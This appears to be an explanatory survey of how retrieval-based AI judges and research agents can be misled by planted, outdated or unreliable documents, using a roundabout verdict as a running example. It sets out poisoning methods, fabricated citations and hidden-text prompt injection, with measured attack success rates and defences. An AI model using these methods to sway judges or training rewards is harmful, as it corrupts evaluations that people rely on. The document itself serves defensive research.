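# Source credibility and planted documents in retrieval for AI judges

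## What is a retrieval-based judge, and which documents can mislead it?

A retrieval-based judge is a language model that fetches documents from a store or the web and uses them to judge an answer, a claim or the outcome of an action, with the documents included in its prompt. Developers use language models as judges because human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of machine-written text. They use the verdicts to compare models, filter outputs and decide which outputs to reward during training. A judge without retrieval has only the text it is given and what it learned in training, so it is weak on recent events and obscure facts. Retrieval corrects much of that weakness, but it also makes the verdict depend on documents that other people wrote, some of whom may have an interest in the result.

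*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the item being evaluated, or several items if the judge compares them. C is the context (the instructions, criteria and examples in the prompt), and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. Retrieval adds text to C. The developer writes the rest of C and can inspect it in advance, but the retrieved text comes from strangers and changes with every item.

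### From item to verdict

Suppose a town council asks an AI model how to cut accidents at a busy crossroads. The model recommends replacing the traffic lights with a roundabout, and the council builds one. Eighteen months later, someone asks a judge whether following the advice turned out well. The judge has to look for evidence in police collision figures, council minutes, the local newspaper and complaints from people who drive through the junction every day, because general knowledge about roundabouts does not settle the question.

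The judge starts with the item, which consists of the advice, what the council did with it, and the question to settle. It then needs a search query. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that uses the question the judged answer was responding to as the query. More elaborate judges run as agents, writing a query, reading the results and writing another. The wording matters because a search for the town's name plus "roundabout success" will return different pages from a search for the name plus "roundabout crash".

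Next, the retriever picks documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the usual design in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the general practice of having a language model answer with retrieved documents in its prompt. One encoder turns the query Q into a vector, another turns each document T into a vector, and the retriever computes a similarity score:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

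Sim can be, for example, the dot product of the two vectors. The system gives the model the k documents with the highest scores. In the default set-up of Zou and colleagues, k is 5, out of 2,681,468 passages. The score does not measure whether T is true. Some systems add a reranker, a model that needs more compute than the retriever, to reorder the retriever's candidates and pass on only the top few.

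The judge then reads the search results, but often only in part. Badshah and colleagues give their judge a title, a text snippet and a web address for each result. Models that can open the page may not do so. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search-augmented models often answer from the snippet alone, so a misleading sentence there can end up in the answer.

The verdict may be a yes, a no, a score or an abstention. Badshah and colleagues let the judge rule from memory when its uncertainty is below a threshold, have it search the web otherwise, and have it abstain if it is still unsure after reading. They set the thresholds on a labelled sample so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. That guarantee assumes later items come from the same distribution as the sample, and someone who writes documents for one specific item breaks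 the assumption. The judge also searches only when it is unsure, so it reads documents when its own knowledge is least able to check them.

The existing system most similar to the roundabout judge comes from the company FutureSearch. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-searching agents to decide how 1,499 questions about late 2025 had turned out. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on each question, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed. An expert who re-checked 100 verdicts found four errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had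 already filtered out questions that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve, and the test included no adversary. The roundabout judge has no resolution rules for "turned out well", so it must decide what counts, such as fewer injuries or shorter queues, as well as what happened.

OpenAI also uses such a judge. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in answers to real ChatGPT prompts. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

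In training, the verdict becomes a reward for the policy, the model whose outputs the judge scores. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieved passages relevant to each response and had a verifier model look for contradictions. The response earned 1 if the verifier found none and 0 otherwise, and the method cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. Under this rule, a response can earn the full reward even if no retrieved passage addresses its claims. Chen and colleagues limited the problem by discarding prompts for which they had found fewer than three web pages. An alternative reward, based on a factuality measure called VeriScore, counts the claims that the evidence supports. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as baselines. Someone trying to sway the judge can satisfy the contradiction rule by keeping contradicting documents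 out of the retrieved passages, but satisfying the support rule takes a document that backs the claim.

### What the judge gains from documents

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges the same items with and without the source material. In one item, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not establish the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault in three separate runs. It flagged the reply when it could also see the three passages, because one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The reply sounds careful and modest, and the mistake can't be detected from its wording.

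A stronger model does not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on RAGTruth, a collection of answers whose errors were marked by human annotators. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of real errors a judge found with the share of its reported errors that were real. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. On a second collection of 1,100 human-labeled claims, they used balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success rates on bad and good claims, so that chance is 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. With the source, false alarms on well-supported claims fell from 43% to 15%.

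These gains are probably an upper limit for a judge that does its own searching, because Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the correct document, which a retriever would have to find. False alarms per error-free answer averaged 7.5 with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different item. Burying the true source among irrelevant documents did far less damage, lowering recall (the share of real errors found) by 2 to 5 points. Their tests also count an answer as wrong if it departs from the source, so a judge in those tests is right to believe whatever it reads. The roundabout judge can't assume that its documents are correct.

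### Four kinds of misleading document

Some documents are honest but unreliable. A resident who saw one near miss writes on a forum that the junction is a death trap, or a blogger confuses it with a roundabout in the next town. Other documents were accurate when written but are now outdated. A month after the opening, the newspaper reported that minor collisions had gone up while drivers got used to the layout, and the report is still online long after the figures fell.

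A planted document is one that somebody places or edits so that the judge will retrieve it and believe it, such as a fake local-news page with invented police statistics. A page may also contain hidden instructions, such as a command for any AI system to answer "yes", written in white text on a white background.

These categories can overlap. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests models with outdated documents, natural distractors and, in the adversarial versions, up to five fabricated and five republished documents per question. An old article that someone republishes under a new date is both outdated and planted. Every sentence in it may have been true when it was first published, so the new date may be the only deceptive part.

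Hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, work differently. They get the judge to obey a command, whereas a judge that falls for an invented statistic has weighed the evidence in front of it and drawn a reasonable conclusion. Zou and colleagues note that earlier work detects injected instructions with high accuracy, but a filter that looks for commands will find none in a page of false collision figures. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two attacks, placing planted knowledge before retrieval and the exploitation of retrieved text after it. Prompt injection has a large literature of its own, and the concern here is content that misleads as evidence.

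### Who could plant evidence, and to what end

Corpus poisoning is the practice of planting documents in a store so that certain questions get the answers an attacker wants. How serious the threat is depends on who can write to the store, what they know about the judge, how many documents they can add and what they want to achieve.

Some sources are much easier for an attacker to write to than others. Only staff can add to an archive of council minutes, so an attacker would have to be an insider or compromise one. Anyone can put up a website or post on a forum, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

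Attackers need to know less about the system's internals than one might expect. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the store nor query the language model. In their black-box setting the attacker has no access to the retriever either. In their white-box setting the attacker knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the system uses a public retriever. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact question in advance. That assumption favours the attacker when a judge writes its own queries, although an attacker could easily guess what someone would type to find out about a particular roundabout. Attackers can also target questions they cannot foresee, and Xu and colleagues found that defence research lags behind attack research on this problem. In their survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks meant to have an effect across many unknown questions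 or records, while only 2 of the 56 defence papers address that case.

The number of planted documents matters relative to k, the number of documents the judge retrieves. If k is 5, five planted documents that closely match the query can displace every genuine one. This is easiest in a data void, a query for which little or no reliable material exists. A query about a single small-town roundabout may well be one.

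The firm that built the roundabout would like a favourable verdict, and a councillor who voted against it would not. If the verdict is used in training, the policy that gave the advice also benefits from approval. An attacker may also prefer that there be no verdict. The judge in *CruxBench* (2026) searches the news to settle forecasting questions and is instructed to declare a question unresolvable when it cannot reconcile conflicting evidence. The rule is sensible, but it means one convincing contrary article may be enough to block a true finding.

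### Measuring success

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions or claims on which the system gives the attacker's answer. What it measures depends on the stage of the pipeline at which the experimenter starts counting.

For example, an attacker might want a judge to approve 100 roundabouts that all went badly. Without planted documents, the judge wrongly approves 10. The attacker plants one document per case. The retriever returns it in 50 cases, and the judge approves 40 of those. In the other 50, the judge never sees the planted document and approves 5, which is its usual error rate. The attack's success rate given retrieval is therefore 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its end-to-end success rate is 45 out of 100, but the attack accounts for only 35 of those approvals, because 10 would have happened anyway.

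Real results also show that the planted texts retrieved most often aren't always the most likely to mislead the system. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that merely repeated the target question, the retriever selected all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The retriever selected only about half of the plausible false passages, yet the system gave the attacker's answer on 69% of questions. With another type of planted text, which the retriever essentially never selected, the rate was still 2%, which can only reflect the system's own errors. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recommends subtracting such a baseline before interpreting any attack result.

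Many experimenters skip retrieval and put the altered document straight into the prompt. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took seven attacks on product recommendation that others had tested this way and ran them through a full pipeline. Among altered documents that had started in tenth place, 79.9% survived retrieval. Attacks built from optimised strings of text succeeded less than 2% of the time end to end. The exact figures do not transfer to false evidence, because the seven attacks relied on injected instructions and optimised strings. But false evidence faces the same obstacle, since an edit that sways the model can also make the document a poorer match for the query.

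Most studies count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears in the output, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same 100 answers for mention and for endorsement, and found that 60 contained the attacker's answer but only 35 endorsed it. They recommend running each question with and without planted documents, and with and without the defence under test. A judge that returns only yes or no can't mention an answer without endorsing it. However, its error rate without planted documents needs more careful measurement, because with only two possible verdicts, every ordinary mistake on a targeted item produces the verdict the attacker wanted.

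## Which sources do language models believe?

When two retrieved documents disagree, the judge's verdict depends on which one it follows. Most of the evidence on which documents models follow comes from models that answer questions, not from judges, and many of the experiments don't use retrieval. The researchers say a model believes a document if its answer agrees with the document.

### Relevance and the signs of credibility

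*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave an early answer. It introduced ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with real web pages that argue for each answer. GPT-4 wrote the questions. Wan and colleagues rephrased each one as a positive and a negative statement and searched Google for both. Two language models labeled each page as arguing yes or no, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the labels matched. From each page they took the 512-token passage most similar to the question. For Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, one of five models they tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

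The model read a question with one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had to answer from those two alone. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave the passage's answer. For a "yes" passage p on a question q:

WR(p, q) = E[1(f(p, p′, q) = yes)], with p′ drawn from the "no" passages on q

Here f is the model's answer, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each contest ran in both orders because models tend to favour a passage based on its position. Each passage was compared with at least five others.

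Wan and colleagues edited the passages to find out what raises the win rate, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, which people take as signs of credibility, made no difference or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when the passage opened with a line stating that the text was about the question.

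An attacker can use a single edit to make a document more likely to be both retrieved and believed, since similarity to the query helps with both. But the planted texts of Zou and colleagues that only echoed the question almost always failed, because they contained no conclusion for the model to adopt.

The ConflictingQA result comes from models that are now several generations old. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, and a model can hardly prefer a food regulator to a blogger if it can't tell which of them wrote the passage. The questions have no agreed answer, so the win rate measures how often a passage persuades the model, not how often the model is wrong.

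### Who said it, and how often

Later experiments put the source back in. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to table A's value, first with no source named and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The difference is the source preference:

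SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Since the facts and sources were fictional, the models could not rely on memory. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with real sources, such preferences can sometimes override the content completely, and that simple instructions often fail to remove them. A fake council page about the roundabout would therefore start with an advantage over a genuine complaint on a forum.

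When Schuster and colleagues put a second copy of a social media user's table in the prompt, still attributed to the same user, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's table, reversing their original ranking. When the heading of a single table instead named two users who agreed, the models still preferred the government's table. The number of users who agreed therefore had little effect compared with the repeated text. An instruction to disregard repetition weakened its effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

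Some newer models are better at telling repetition from independent evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 invented scenarios in which reports conflict. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, repeating a report shifted the model's choices by 2.0 percentage points. A second speaker passing on the same observation shifted them by 5.7 points, and a second speaker with a separate observation shifted them by 58.7. A judge should treat three news sites that copied the same press release in roughly this way. But the order of the reports on the page also shifted the model's choices, by 43.7 points. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that models were less likely to give up an earlier belief when the document confirming it came first.

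### Recognising a good source and acting on it

A judge could guard against planted documents by identifying which sources deserve trust and ruling accordingly. Models are much better at identifying trustworthy sources than at using that assessment in their rulings.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well language models recognize authority, using two collections. One holds 10,000 web domains, each with a score from 0 to 9 based on PageRank, Google's measure of how many well-linked pages link to a site. The other holds 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, each scored by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. Five open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters ranked the items by authority. The best result on web domains was a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the model saw only the domain names.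 Adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse. For example, when Qwen3-32B ranked a whole list at once, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.56. The text did help when two sites had nearly the same PageRank.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether models could use this recognition to filter sources and answer more accurately. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on topics like medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing strong and weak sources. Without a filter, the five models answered between 51% and 58% correctly, little better than guessing. When a model first scored the sources by their web addresses and passed on only the best few, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Filtering by relevance often lowered accuracy. For example, Llama-3-8B dropped from 51% to 38% when it kept only the page it rated most relevant. This fits the ConflictingQA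 finding, because if models already give relevance too much weight, selecting for more of it will not help them.

However, PageRank is a questionable standard. Yao and colleagues note that some official websites score low because few pages link to them. A small town's collision statistics would probably score low for the same reason. A filter that uses only a page's address also rates a planted post on a famous site as highly as the site itself.

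Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether models use what they recognise. In each scenario, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account to accept. Then they exchanged the two records and asked again. If source 2 supports answer B, the effect of the exchange is:

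Δ = P(B | source 2 has the better record) − P(B | source 1 has the better record)

A model that always followed the better record would score 100 points, and one that ignored the records would score 0.

| Model | Picked the source with the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
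| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models correctly identified which source had the better record, but one gave that record no weight in its verdicts. Giving the record little weight is not necessarily a mistake, because the scenarios have no single correct answer and a model may rely on something else. GPT-5.4 gave a lot of weight to whether reports came from independent observations. Still, a developer who checks only that a judge can identify the reliable source learns very little about its verdicts. Wan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2024, when models' ratings of how convincing passages were bore little relation to which passages won.

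The weighting can change with the prompt. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, restating the facts about each source just before the decision raised the effect of the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one model and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. Adding a rule on how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. Neither change had any real effect on how a smaller Qwen model used the records.

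Confidence raises a related problem. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with the rules of Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a probability that evidence should move. One rule says that if evidence E′ supports a hypothesis H more strongly than E″ does, then, given background knowledge θ:

P(H | E′, θ) > P(H | E″, θ)

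Researchers wrote pairs of evidence for science questions. Both versions contained the right answer, but one came from an authoritative source rather than an anonymous post, or was detailed rather than vague, recent rather than older, or experimental rather than observational. The models reported higher confidence with the stronger version every time. Their accuracy was also higher with recent and experimental evidence, but it was lower with the authoritative source and the detailed text.

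False evidence could have the same effect. On a set of school mathematics problems, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo worked explanations that contradicted the correct ones. Its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, while its average confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93. On science questions its confidence fell slightly, so the effect is not general. Even so, a planted document may remove the doubt that would have led a judge like that of Badshah and colleagues to abstain.

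### Invented references in front of a judge

The most direct evidence on judges concerns authority bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because it cites impressive sources. These references are part of the answer being judged, so the policy can write them itself without access to a document store. Early tests used crude references. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model make up a book to support a sentence, with a random author, year and page number.

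Yin, Wu and colleagues (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026) gave AI judges 500 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They had a language model add fabricated citations and scholarly wording to the wrong answer, and left the correct one plain. For example, one wrong answer cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about what guessing would give.

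Some of these errors would have occurred without any citations, but the published results don't show how many because they include no run on the unaltered answers. A parallel test on TruthfulQA questions is a rough substitute. Instead of adding citations, the researchers made the wrong answers sound completely certain and the right ones hesitant. Opus 4.6 scored 99.0% and Gemma 92.8%, so the citations seem to account for most of the errors.

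Accuracy rose to 90.6% for Opus 4.6, 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.8% for Gemma when the prompt warned the judge about authority bias and told it to ignore references and judge the content. Having the judge review its own verdict for bias was less effective. Of the 106 verdicts that Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. Typically, when the review failed, the model recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but kept the verdict because the answer was relevant to the question. For example, one question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The model noted in its review that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed no link, but still kept its verdict for the answer in which the paper had confirmed one.

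References affect models' judgement, but models do not simply believe whatever carries one. *Style Outweighs Substance (2024)* describes attempts to raise a model's scores by adding references, including genuine ones, to its answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave no higher scores, and in many cases it called the citations unnecessary and marked the answer down. Those references were decoration on general answers, while Yin, Wu and colleagues tied each invention to the specific claim in dispute. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) present a benchmark, which is also called AuthorityBench, that crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Across seven models, any citation raised the rate of hallucination compared with none, and the effect was strongest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the cited journal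 hardly mattered.

### One false document in a research task

A judge that runs its own searches finds false claims among other material and must decide how to treat them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using research agents, which plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. They built a framework called MisKnow-Agent to plant documents in the agents' investigations, and used 100 tasks from an existing benchmark.

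For each task, a model first wrote a plan containing a false conclusion, five invented institutions at each of three levels of authority, and a rule for deciding whether a report had adopted the conclusion. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. Its false conclusion is that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian introduced a setting that solves the problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field now use it. The model then wrote documents supporting the conclusion in four styles: research paper, news article, blog and social media post. One document per institution in each style would give 60 per task, or 6,000 in all, and 5,933 remained after checks and revisions. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false.

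Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without putting anything on the public web. They ran each agent on three language models. They counted a success only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion, the stricter of the two measures that Dahal and Xiong compared. No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one.

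| What the researchers varied | Setting | Six open-source set-ups, mean | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 1 | 54.7% | 27% |
| | 3 | 61.0% | 54% |
| Authority of the institution | High | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
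| Stage of entry | First search | 40.5% | not tested |
| | Later searches | 44.2% | not tested |
| | Just before writing | 85.5% | not tested |

The position of the planted documents in the search results made almost no difference to adoption, which was 66.2% when they were at the top of the list, 65.5% when they were spread through it and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. The lists were short, with ten ordinary results per query, so the agents probably read everything on them. An attacker who can get a page into the top ten may not need to rank it first.

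Adding more documents had little effect on the open-source agents, and five worked no better than three. Schuster and colleagues did find a strong repetition effect, but they gave their models exact copies of one table alongside a single conflicting table, with no reason to favour either side except the source.

Style affected which sources the models believed, which revises the ConflictingQA result. Models favored research papers over social media posts in all six set-ups, by 23.5 points on average, compared with 14.8 points for high over low authority. The style gap reflects more than appearance, because the posts were also much shorter than the papers and left out most of the invented supporting detail. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, was far more sensitive to authority and adopted only 8% of conclusions from low-authority institutions. However, Zhu and colleagues had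 to supply its documents as local files, which an agent may treat differently from documents it finds online.

Timing had the largest effect. The agent adopted a document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived with the first search results, and in 85.5% when it arrived after the last search, too late to be checked against further sources.

Zhu and colleagues also measured retrieval and adoption separately, and found that similar overall rates can arise in different ways. WebThinker running on the model Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. On Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved a planted document in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. Greater general ability did not reliably protect an agent. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest of the three models on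 a standard index, had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker.

### Detecting a false document and resisting it

Before any of these tests, five language models with web search judged whether each document was misleading, and all five classed all 5,933 as misleading. Three of the five were the models that ran the agents. The same model could therefore identify a document as misleading when asked about it, but endorse its conclusion in a report written during an investigation.

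The detection score is perfect because Zhu and colleagues used the same five models to filter the collection. They sent back for rewriting any document that at least one model judged real, and kept only those that all five rejected. The score therefore does not show how often these models would catch a false document in general. The checkers also searched a web that contained none of the planted documents, whereas the agents' search results included them. Even so, the gap is large, and it resembles the failure of the reviewing judge that spotted a fake citation but kept its verdict.

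The question asked is probably part of the explanation. A checker asked to decide whether a document is misleading will look for contradictions, while an agent asked to recommend a way of modelling an electric field will look for a usable method, which the planted paper offers.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks whose answers can be worked out by combining ordinary records, such as delivery logs and certificates, though no single record states the answer. The adversarial version keeps all the records and adds one summary that states a wrong answer outright. With the summary added, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 88.7% to 1.0%. GPT-5.4 also ran fewer searches, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1, and assembled a complete chain of records in 16% of tasks instead of 45%. When it was given all the records and the false summary at once, it answered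 91 of 100 tasks correctly. The model could do the reasoning, but when it had to search for the records itself, it often stopped once it had found something that looked like an answer.

A judge has to decide whether a given claim is true, so its task is closer to that of the checkers than to that of the research agents. Adoption rates from open-ended reports may therefore overstate the danger. But the judge is ruling on the policy's answer and uses the retrieved documents to do so. Unless its instructions say otherwise, it isn't asked to check whether the documents themselves are true. Many judges also search once and rule immediately, so every document reaches them at the point where Zhu and colleagues measured 85.5%. Some read only search snippets, and the MisKnow-Agent documents came with snippets written to convey the false conclusion on their own.

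How directly the honest evidence states the answer also matters. When Kim and colleagues mixed correct explanations with contradictory sentences, the models' accuracy stayed close to its level with correct explanations alone. In *DRNOISE*, replacing one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer directly raised GPT-5.4's score under attack from 12 to 63 out of 100. A judge is in a fairly good position if some honest document plainly contradicts the planted one. For the roundabout, the honest evidence may be several years of collision tables that somebody has to compare, while a fake news page can state that injuries fell by 40%. Many of the MisKnow-Agent conclusions are hard to refute because they describe things that don't exist, such as made-up software settings, and people rarely publish pages saying that such things don't exist.

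### Two defences

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, where between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without any defence. The first was an instruction at the start of the task to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent ones supported it, and to qualify or drop any claim with weaker support. This reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%, depending on the language model. The second was another agent that searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report, then kept, corrected or removed the claim. This reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%.

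Using both defences together gave the best result for two of the three models, with adoption as low as 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination left adoption at 62%, worse than either defence alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest this was partly because the second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation. Any judge that checks its evidence by searching the same sources again runs that risk.

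How specific the instruction is also matters. In *DRNOISE*, a general request to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score under attack only from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64, but they were written with the knowledge that the false document would be a summary.

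## What do poor and outdated sources do when nobody is attacking?

A judge can reach a wrong verdict even when nobody is trying to mislead it, because ordinary search results include pages that are carelessly written or out of date.

### Unreliable websites in ordinary results

To check how common bad pages are, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 invented users and collected the top Google results. GPT-4.1 classed 380 of the 8,933 pages, or 4.3%, as probable content farms (sites that publish shallow, keyword-stuffed articles to attract search traffic). If such pages appeared independently, about one search in five would have at least one in its first five results. In a second test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Search changed 46 answers, and in most of those cases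 the model became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often after reading sources such as anecdotal blogs.

The main experiment measured how a bad page among the search results affects an agent's answer. It used 300 harmless questions, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. For each question, a model wrote an unreliable web page dated to the day of the test, and the researchers added it below the five genuine results of the agent's first search. They counted how often the final answer showed the intended bad outcome, such as repeating the page's false claim.

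| Model | One search, using the question as the query | Model chooses up to three searches | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

Misinformation had the highest average success rate in all three designs. With a single search, it succeeded 78.3% of the time across 15 models, compared with 60.8% for prompt injection. GPT-5 followed 5.0% of the injected commands but repeated 35.6% of the misinformation.

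These rates overstate the danger of an average bad page, because Dong and colleagues kept only the questions where the page had already misled a baseline agent running on Qwen3-8B. The models also date from 2025. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites made little difference. When another model screened the results first, the rate halved, although the screener caught only 44.2% of the bad pages.

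Training might work where warnings do not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to use the sound parts of a contaminated search result and leave the rest. They wrote 1,300 training examples in which the search result mixes the evidence needed with material such as a wrong summary, stale information or an injected command. Apart from a penalty for length, the reward was:

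- r = −1 if the model adopts forbidden content or fails to search
- r = +1 if it searches, answers correctly and completely, and adopts no forbidden content
- r = 0 otherwise

On 325 test questions, the share of responses that met every condition rose from 22.5% before training to 25.5% after training with rewards assigned by fixed rules, and to 26.5% with rewards assigned by a language model. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The untrained model already answered 276 questions correctly, but 203 of those responses also contained a forbidden phrase. The scorer searches the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and it excuses a phrase only if the model rejects it in nearby words. Some of the failures may therefore be cases where the model considered a false claim without accepting it, the difference between mention and endorsement that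 Dahal and Xiong measured. Training consisted of only 130 updates to a small model, so these results are little evidence of what larger efforts would achieve.

In a pilot test, the same model and a 9-billion-parameter version picked out the useful information in all 100 examples that contained outdated material. Models have had much more trouble in experiments with real outdated documents.

### Documents that used to be true

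An outdated document covers the exact subject of the query and often has no date, so a retriever tends to rank it about as high as its replacement.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia to measure how often a search engine retrieves outdated documents. They compared monthly snapshots from 2024 to find facts that had changed, then built 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both old and new versions of the articles. An outdated document appeared in the top five results for 88.4% of questions and a current one for 87.1%. Penalising older documents reduced the rate for outdated documents to 49.5%, but also reduced the rate for current ones to 70.2%.

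Ouyang and colleagues scored models' answers as +1 if correct, 0 if the model expressed uncertainty and −1 if wrong or misleading. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.0 out of 100 when it read the current passage and six irrelevant ones. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the score to 63.9 and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4.6% to 15.9%. This happened even though every passage carried a last-modified date and the prompt gave the current date and told the model to prefer the most current information. The models did more harm when the search found only outdated evidence than when it found nothing relevant, because they answered confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

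Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had told judges for four decades to defer to federal agencies. Despite the title, the documents are genuine. The measure covers only the set E of questions that a model answers correctly without any document:

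P = (1/|E|) Σ 1[answer(q, d) ≠ y*], summed over the questions in E

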